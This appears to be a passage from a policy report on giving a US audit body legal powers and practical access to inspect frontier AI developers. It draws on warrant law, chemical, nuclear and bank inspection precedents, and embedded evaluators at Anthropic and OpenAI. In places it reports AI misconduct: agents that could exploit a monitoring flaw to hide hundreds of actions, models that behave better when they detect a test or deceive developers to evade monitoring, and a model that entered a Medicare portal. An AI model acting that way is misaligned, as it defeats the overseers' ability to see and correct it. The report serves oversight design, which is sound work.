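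The Court narrowed the exception in 2015, in City of Los Angeles v. Patel. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement to show the register because hoteliers had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before they had to comply. It said it had recognised only alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards as closely regulated industries. It declined to add hotels because running one poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

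AI developers could have trouble arguing that their work poses no such risk, since several have published warnings about it. The industry is new, but that may not matter much. In Donovan v. Dewey, a 1981 case about mines, the Court said it would be absurd if emerging and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, escaped these inspections only because their regulation was recent.

On the other hand, the federal government does not license AI developers and has few rules written for them. The Court did not consider hotels closely regulated, even though they needed licences and had to follow many rules. The government would also have to show that it needed to inspect without a warrant. It could argue that a company can delete logs in minutes, but a judge can issue an administrative warrant without the company's knowledge, which largely answers that argument.

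Congress could write a law that relied on the exception, but developers would challenge it, and inspections might stop while the courts decided. A law that required warrants would be safer and would add little to the audit body's work beyond some paperwork before each visit.

### An unannounced visit to an AI developer

If Congress created an audit body, its officials would not need a warrant to enter a developer's headquarters with the company's consent. The company could limit or withdraw that consent.

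If the company refuses entry, the officials present an administrative warrant that lists the rooms, computer systems and kinds of records they may examine, and the dates of the visit. If the company still keeps them out, a judge can hold it in contempt of court.

Inspectors who enter a developer's headquarters may find very little there, because most of the training history sits on servers, often in another state and sometimes in a data centre that belongs to another company. A warrant for the headquarters does not cover that data centre. The law would have to require the developer's staff to log in and retrieve records wherever they are stored, and to cover the companies that rent out the servers.

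The officials might also want to test a model. Its parameters are files, so a subpoena or warrant could cover a copy. But a copy is of little use without the software and chips to run it, and courts may hesitate to rule that an ordinary power to demand documents also lets the government make a developer set up a working model. Congress could avoid this dispute by passing a law that explicitly requires developers to do so.

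Audits could also affect the rights of developers' customers. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Chatrie v. United States that police carry out a search when they make Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Developers train some models on conversations with users, who might argue that making a developer hand over those conversations is also a search. Auditors would rarely need to know who the users were, so the law could let the developer remove names first.

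If the officials found evidence of a crime, they could normally pass it to prosecutors, but they could not use an administrative warrant to conduct a criminal investigation. In Michigan v. Clifford, a 1984 case about a house fire, the Supreme Court said that investigators whose main aim is to gather evidence of a crime need an ordinary criminal warrant. An audit body with FBI agents on its staff would have to be especially careful, because a defence lawyer could argue that the whole visit had been a criminal search.

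### How American chemical plants admit inspectors

Congress has already given inspectors access to private companies with valuable secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the OPCW's international inspectors into American plants, and the Commerce Department arranges most visits to private companies.

When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the government first asks the owner for consent. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can apply to a judge for an administrative warrant, in a hearing the company does not attend. The government must explain why the convention covers the plant, how the OPCW selected it, and what the inspectors will look at and when. Once the inspection is authorised, anyone who wilfully blocks or delays the inspectors breaks the law. It is also illegal to wilfully fail to keep the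 required records.

Challenge inspections, which follow an accusation, are harder to authorise than routine ones. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The Senate insisted on this in 1997, before it agreed to ratify the convention. The standard appears stricter than the Constitution requires, since the Supreme Court said in the Barlow's case that specific evidence of a violation can also support an administrative warrant. An AI law that copied the criminal-warrant requirement would hinder the audit body after a tip from an employee, when speed would matter most.

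The 1998 act also requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team and bars employees of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency from doing so. This reassures companies that a chemical weapons inspection will not lead to a fine for a safety or environmental violation. AI developers would probably ask for similar limits, such as a ban on bringing copyright or tax officials. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI law would let a president shield a favoured developer, so Congress might at least require the president to give written reasons for a refusal.

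### What American agencies can already demand

The FTC has the broadest existing power to question AI developers. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order a company to answer written questions about its business and practices, even without suspecting a violation. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven companies how they tested chatbots that act as companions. When it suspects a violation, the FTC can also issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas for documents and testimony.

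On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC normally keeps the details of investigations confidential, so the public may not learn for a long time which records the agency has requested.

The FTC could examine some of the same things an audit body would. If a company told customers that it tested every model for dangerous abilities and had not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. It would have a weaker case over a model that no customer ever used. Its staff also depend on the information companies send them.

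Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, also allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department has used it for compulsory surveys of industries such as chipmaking. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to require developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules. Section 705 also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it, so it would be a weak foundation for a permanent body.

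Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, the final text rules out any licensing or permit system and promises to protect companies' confidential information and intellectual property. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, expects the scheme to apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability. Officials can test the models they receive, but the order gives them no right to the training records.

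Companies may feel less free to refuse than the text suggests. Lau and colleagues report that in the same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public use, and did not lift the controls until the end of June.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make such reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could get another 30. The bill would cover more of the training history than the June order does, but developers would have to submit a model only before releasing it or after changing it substantially, so the bill would not have covered the model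 that entered the Medicare portal.

Another proposal, the TRAIN Act, would give subpoena power to private parties. Copyright owners could use it to find out which of their works a developer had trained on. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the bill as introduced. If it passed, copyright owners could demand training records that no federal safety official has a specific right to see.

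Congress itself can issue subpoenas. Democrats will control that power in both houses from 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Senator Ed Markey implied on election night that his party would issue many subpoenas. A committee can question executives under oath and publish what it learns. But its priorities change with every election, and it has few staff who could interpret a training log.

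### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed federal proposal, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive reports from developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

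The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sorts developers into levels by size, and each level has all the duties of the level below plus additional ones.

| Developer | Test | Information it must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | A public report with each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
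| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A public safety framework, a yearly audit report, a register entry naming its owners, and regular summaries of the risks of using its models internally |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Reports by a licensed private assessor at least every six months, with the supporting papers on request |

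Spending counts as well as revenue, so a company with rich investors and few customers could still fall into the higher groups. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally capable model with half the computing power, officials could not extend the law to cover it.

The bill would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The definition covers stolen or altered parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

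The Medicare intrusion did far less harm than that, so it would count only if it amounted to "loss of control", which the bill does not define. If the bill had been law and the incident had counted, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department by about 15 August, three days after its security team had the intrusion on record and almost four weeks before it emailed the Australian government. The bill would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

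The required report could also be very short. It would include the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, perhaps including logs.

The bill is much weaker on investigation. It gives officials no power to issue subpoenas, enter buildings or question engineers. They would learn about a company's internal practices mainly from private assessors, who would have a right of access to its records, systems and staff. For the very large developers, the Under Secretary and the attorney general could ask for the assessor's full report and supporting papers. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident, but the private assessor would carry it out.

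Officials would get less information about developers in the middle group. These developers could stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, so the auditor's files might contain little evidence. The attorney general could request only a redacted version of the report. The bill appears to contradict itself about the Under Secretary, who would receive an unredacted copy under one provision and a redacted copy under another.

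The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules and would then get documents and testimony through discovery, but someone would first have to find enough evidence to sue.

### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by the start of December and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before new members take office on 3 January. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November but had not released the text a week later.

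As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. It specifically mentions requirements to give auditors access to models, training data and source code, so a state could not easily set up its own audit body. The main change in Trahan's revision is that it would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

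Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and far short of the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. An audit body with its own investigators would need even more support, because it would go beyond anything in the bipartisan bill.

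### Europe, New York and California

The European Union already has stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained those models, including the main design choices, where the data came from and how much computing power they used. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can fine providers for incomplete or misleading answers.

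If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

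Neither article allows AI Office officials to enter a company's premises or question its staff. The Commission has had these powers in competition cases for decades, and its officials regularly make unannounced visits to companies they suspect of fixing prices. The duties also mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, so the AI Office might struggle to get records of an experimental model in a Californian data centre.

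California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, usually every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 does not create inspectors, but the state's attorney general can sue and has general powers to subpoena records.

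New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the normal reporting period to 72 hours and creates an office for large AI developers in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Developers must tell the office who owns them, and the office can write further rules. It is the closest thing in current American law to a standing regulator of frontier AI. The act does not give the office the right to enter a developer's premises or take a model for testing, but its parent department has generations of experience examining banks as a permanent inspectorate.

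The White House has opposed such laws even in Republican states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports and let whistleblowers sue. The bill passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter.

### What a law for an audit body would need

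The law would first have to say which companies it covers. The 10^26 threshold is a workable start because developers already calculate their training compute, but officials should be able to lower it as well as raise it. The law would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, which a definition can easily miss. According to Broadband Breakfast, another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, requires incident reports only for systems that a company offers to others, and only for incidents outside structured testing. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

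Second, auditors need developers to have a legal duty to keep records. The FRONTIER Act requires companies to keep audit reports, the documents supporting their assessments and any text they redact, mostly for five years. It does not require them to keep the training history. American law punishes people who destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, but this does not cover a company that deletes old checkpoints to save storage before anyone has thought of investigating.

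The EU requires the European representatives of foreign developers to keep technical documentation for ten years. An American law could set the same period for records that take up little space, such as data lists, graders' code, scheduling logs and release memos. Full checkpoints are far larger, so the law might require only one from the end of each main stage of training. Auditors would also need the power to order a company to preserve other records immediately while it challenged a demand in court. The Supreme Court suggested something similar in the Patel case, when it said that police could guard a hotel's register until a judge had heard the owner's objection.

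Developers would need a clear duty to answer the audit body's questions. The duty could include a deadline, a signed statement by a senior manager that the answer is complete, and private interviews with staff. Some engineers would refuse to talk because they feared prosecution, as scientists did in Iraq. Congress could let the body ask the Justice Department to promise that prosecutors would not use an engineer's answers against them. This could make it harder to convict someone who had done serious wrong.

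A ban on obstruction should cover rigging tests as well as denying entry and destroying documents. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly give inspectors a model with extra safeguards, or train a model to behave better when it detects a test. The law could make it an offence to give inspectors a model that differs from the one in use without disclosing the difference.

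Auditors also need people inside the company to tell them where to look. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident in confidence, but it would not protect employees who do so from being fired. An earlier draft from June included that protection for employees and independent contractors who reported a violation of federal law or regulations on AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A separate whistleblower bill has been pending in a House committee since May 2025.

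SB 53 protects a smaller group, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. But it also protects those employees when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public and no law has been broken, which the June draft would not have done.

The June draft alone would also not have protected every employee who revealed that a company had broken a promise, because breaking a promise is not always illegal. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If Congress combined the two texts, an engineer or contractor who reported that a company had skipped a test promised in its framework would be reporting a violation of federal law, and the company could not legally fire them for it.

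## Access inside a company and the protection of its secrets

An inspector admitted to a developer's offices still needs a login, and someone has to decide which systems the inspector can use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work in their offices this year, and the terms of those visits show how important that decision is.

### From test queries to a permanent desk

At the lowest level of access, inspectors send a model questions or tasks and read its responses, as a customer would. They learn how the model behaves in the situations they thought to test, but not which other models the company has or whether its staff use the same version. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, describes the usual position of outside evaluators as "limited, precarious and often remote".

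Inspectors can check whether a company's reasoning is sound if they can read internal documents such as risk reports, test results and launch memos. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked the reasoning in an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and question framing in a survey that Anthropic relied on.

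A reviewer of documents sees only what the company wrote down and chose to send. A METR employee who worked on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta describes this problem on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to send questions with an obvious connection to that risk and could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" without having the blueprints.

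The next level is access to the model's parameters and the code that trained it. Inspectors can then test earlier checkpoints, retrain a copy slightly to check for hidden abilities, and read the graders' code. For the model that entered the Medicare portal, they could find out whether the graders checked how it got its answers. But they could not be sure from the code alone that the company ran this version of the code in June, or whether managers knew about its faults.

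Inspectors can use logs to establish which version ran, and internal messages to see who raised a concern and what happened next. They would still miss conversations held in person or on private phones, and anything the company had already deleted.

Inspectors who work at the company all year can watch decisions as people make them and ask engineers to explain strange log entries. The company also has less chance to prepare for them than for visiting inspectors. However, they can't be everywhere or read everything, and being on site helps little if they can't access the logs and the code.

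### Whole-Lab Inspection

AI Frontiers' August 2026 commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes combining all of this in a "Whole-Lab Inspection". Inspectors would work beside a company's staff in its offices and data centres. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code repositories and compute telemetry (data on what jobs the chips are running). They could question employees and examine hardware, but could not operate the company's systems. The proposal is meant for a joint slowdown in which the United States and China would inspect each other's companies. A national audit body could use the same method without admitting foreign inspectors.

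The commentary argues that this could start quickly because companies already monitor themselves. It claims that most record employees' screens and keystrokes, to produce training data and help with automation, and constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors would then need little more than read-only accounts. The claim about computing jobs is convincing, because sharing out tens of thousands of chips requires software that records who used them, but outsiders can't easily check how many companies record keystrokes.

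Even where the records exist, somebody has to read them, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Medicare intrusion showed. The commentary suggests that AI agents could search the data and pass possible violations to human inspectors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, because they had too much material for their six days on site. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

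A company's monitoring can also be flawed. Last summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test the system that monitors its internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from the system. Inspectors who relied on it would have missed those actions too. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits have not verified this.

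Staff would probably change their habits too. Unlike the Iraqis who wrote the progress reports that inspectors seized in 1991, engineers would know that an inspector could read any of their messages. They might discuss awkward subjects only in person, although a company with thousands of employees can't operate without written communication.

Existing monitoring would therefore help inspectors most with large training runs, which they could find by starting, as the commentary suggests, with the jobs that use the most computing power. An audit body would also need to establish smaller facts, such as whether a team skipped a safety test before giving colleagues a new model. Skipping a test uses no computing power and may leave no log, so inspectors would have to know that the test was due and ask for the result.

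### Opening the research to everyone

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, goes much further. It also proposes an agreement between the United States and China, and its main mechanism is "total research transparency". As Planned Obsolescence summarises it, anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. The models' parameters would stay inaccessible, even to the researchers, and so would customers' data.

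Under such a system, an outsider who noticed something odd could investigate it without first persuading the company that it mattered. Researchers at rival companies could check one another's work, and they have the expertise to spot violations and a motive to report them. It would be harder to train a secret loyalty into a model if thousands of strangers could look through the training data.

Companies would lose most of the value of their research, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR employee likes the idea but expects governments to settle for a more limited system of outside auditing. An audit body could still adopt one part of the idea by letting its inspectors ask open-ended questions. They could then ask a company to explain its whole training process and decide afterwards which parts mattered.

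### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Under the terms described in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive details but not findings it disliked. Sam Altman soon also promised evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

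But in the negotiations that followed, both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as of 5 October, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking for the right to approve whole reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity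 nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The AI blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Length and staff | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
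| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects which staff they may interview and can withhold material on grounds such as security |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a second, broader assessment is still under discussion |
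| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's assessors will see valuable material, including checkpoints and training data, but they do not have an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,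 and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This protects the company from rumours, but a government inspector could instead question the staff under oath.

As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such checks were the first task on Amodei's list and would be the main work of an audit body. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer, since METR may publish findings about the company's practices. Both programmes are voluntary, and both companies chose their evaluators.

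Employees may also be nervous about talking to inspectors. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff members, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but colleagues who are unsure may say nothing. That is a good reason for a law to explicitly protect conversations with inspectors.

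In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made embedded evaluators one of five principles he wants in legislation.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has stationed its own inspectors at them since the late 1970s, usually two or more at each. A resident inspector typically begins the day by reading the control room's overnight logs and talking to the operators. The inspector then attends the plant's planning meeting, walks through the buildings and watches tests and repairs. Specialists from the regional office visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection.

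Federal rules require the plant's owner to provide an office for resident inspectors and give them the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector is on the way unless the inspector asks them to. Resident inspectors normally move to another plant within seven years.

An AI audit body could copy nearly all of this. Instead of free access to the reactor building, its inspectors would have accounts that open the same systems as a senior engineer's, without having to request each file. The rule against announcements would become a ban on alerting colleagues when an inspector opens their project.

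Resident inspectors can still miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over several years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant. People could rarely reach that part of the reactor, and the residents depended largely on the owner to inspect it. AI inspectors would similarly depend on a developer for anything that took weeks of specialist work to examine.

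Permanent inspectors also stay only as long as the government funds them. In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was close to finalising plans to cut safety and security inspections (Camacho, 2026, *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*). The plans followed an order from President Trump to reorganise the agency and speed up reactor approvals. A law for an AI audit body could set a minimum number of inspectors at each large developer, so that an administration could not quietly remove them.

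### Bank examiners and the risk of growing too close

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keep teams at the largest American banks throughout the year. Examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can show them legally privileged documents and keep the privilege against everyone else. Anthropic withholds such documents from METR, and Congress could remove one reason for doing so by giving AI developers the same protection.

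Most of what bank examiners find stays confidential. This makes banks more open with them, but it also gives the public little chance to notice when examiners do a bad job.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect. One difference is size. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. JPMorgan Chase, a far larger company, had about 65 examiners from the Comptroller's office on site in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had failed to send the examiners some regular reports and that the examiners had been slow to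 notice. More staff would help an AI audit body, but someone would also have to track which reports were due and follow up on missing ones.

Examiners who spend years inside a bank may start to see its problems as its managers do. A review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. In 2014 journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made while examining Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. She said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this.

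AI inspectors would face at least as much temptation. They would share the engineers' interests and often their friends, and some would hope for a job paying several times their government salary. Rotating inspectors helps if it is done much more slowly than in the Iraq Survey Group. A reasonable compromise might be to keep inspectors at one developer for three or four years and replace them one at a time. A second team that had never worked at the company could review the findings. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and a longer ban might suit an industry with so few employers.

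### What companies fear losing

A thief who copied a frontier model's parameters would have most of what the developer spent billions of dollars to make. A rival who learned the training methods could skip months of failed experiments. Developers also hold customers' conversations and details of their own security.

Companies worry most about inspectors taking what they learn to competitors. Reuters reports that two remedies are under discussion for private evaluators. Company employees would observe the evaluators as they worked, and nobody embedded at one developer could work at another at the same time. The ban on simultaneous work is sensible for a government body too. But having employees observe inspectors would make private conversations with staff nearly impossible, and the company would learn what inspectors suspected from the files they chose. Clubic reports that Anthropic and METR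 have a different safeguard, which bars the METR team from sharing its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Restricting each inspector to one company helps protect secrets, but an inspector who knows only one company can't tell whether its practices are unusually careless. An audit body could keep its field teams separate and let a few senior staff compare their findings.

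Companies also fear publication. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. This is a good reason to redact public reports, but a much weaker reason to withhold the information from inspectors, who can keep it confidential.

The hardest disputes concern secrets that auditors need as evidence. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify this. Some architectures would let a model reason in numbers that nobody can read, rather than in English, which would make its plans much harder to monitor. METR asked the four companies in its report whether they used such designs and had to accept their word that they did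 not. Under managed access, which chemical inspectors already practise, one or two inspectors could read the relevant code, check the company's answer and leave without a copy, and the rest of their team would never see the architecture.

### Reading rooms and cleared staff

Lawyers have long used reading rooms to examine an opponent's source code. The reviewer hands over phone and camera at the door, works at a computer with no internet connection, and may print only a few pages. OpenAI applied similar rules last summer, when the METR and Redwood researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

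The company usually controls the room where outsiders inspect its files, which can put their work at risk. In 2024, lawyers for the New York Times were searching OpenAI's training data for the newspaper's articles on machines that OpenAI provided. OpenAI engineers erased much of the lawyers' search work from one of the machines. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a system change that the lawyers had requested. An audit body should therefore keep its notes and search results on its own computers, even if the company's files stay on company machines.

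Inspectors could also have security clearances, which the government grants after investigating a person's finances, foreign contacts and past. A clearance would reassure developers and let inspectors see intelligence about attempts to steal models. But getting one can take many months, and requiring one would exclude most foreign citizens, in a field that employs many of them. The body could require clearances only for staff who handle model parameters or classified material. All federal employees already risk dismissal and up to a year in prison if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authority.

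Inspectors seldom need to take away a copy of a model's parameters. They can run their tests on the developer's machines and record a hash of the parameter file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the model. If they return a year later, they can recompute the hash to confirm that the model is the same. A hash can't restore a deleted file, so the developer could deposit encrypted copies of a few important checkpoints and split the key with the government, so that neither could open them alone.

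### Trade secrets as property

American law treats trade secrets as property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court considered safety data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. Congress had allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to use it when judging competitors' products.

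The Court based its decision on what the government had promised. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so the government might have to pay if it disclosed secrets submitted in those years. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted after Congress changed the rules in 1978, because the company had known the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products. A law on AI audits should therefore establish what the body may publish before the body starts collecting information.

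AI developers could argue that the second half of the ruling does not apply to them, since they need no federal permission to train a model and would receive nothing in return for their secrets. Tobacco companies won a comparable case in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish their ingredient lists. An audit body that kept what it saw confidential would face much less legal risk than a law requiring total research transparency, which might require the government to pay developers enormous sums.

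### The inspectorate as a target

An audit body with files from every frontier developer would attract foreign intelligence services, and the federal government has a poor record of keeping secrets. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the background investigation records of 21.5 million people, including many with security clearances. In 2023 hackers that Microsoft traced to China read the email of the commerce secretary, whose department now tests frontier models.

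AI Frontiers replies that inspections would change little because states can already steal these secrets. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on Slack, and a government could bribe them or break into the network. This may be true, but it won't reassure a developer that has spent heavily on security, and it doesn't address the worry about ordinary competitors. If an auditing body stored several companies' secrets together, a thief could also steal them without breaking into each company.

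The auditing body could reduce the risk of leaks and theft by collecting less. It needs its own copies of the records that support a finding, but it could keep these on a network with no internet connection, in a separate store for each developer. Model parameters and most training data could stay with the developer. The body's inspectors would still add to the number of people who might leak or sell a secret, but a thief who wanted the model itself would still have to break into the developer's systems.

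## Reconstructing how a model was trained

Inspectors with a right to see a developer's records and log in to its systems still have to work out how a model was trained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the work between confirming that declared training happened as described and ruling out undeclared large-scale work. The paper considers rival governments that expect each other to cheat, but a national audit body would also need to know that a developer's declaration was correct and complete.

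### Freezing the records

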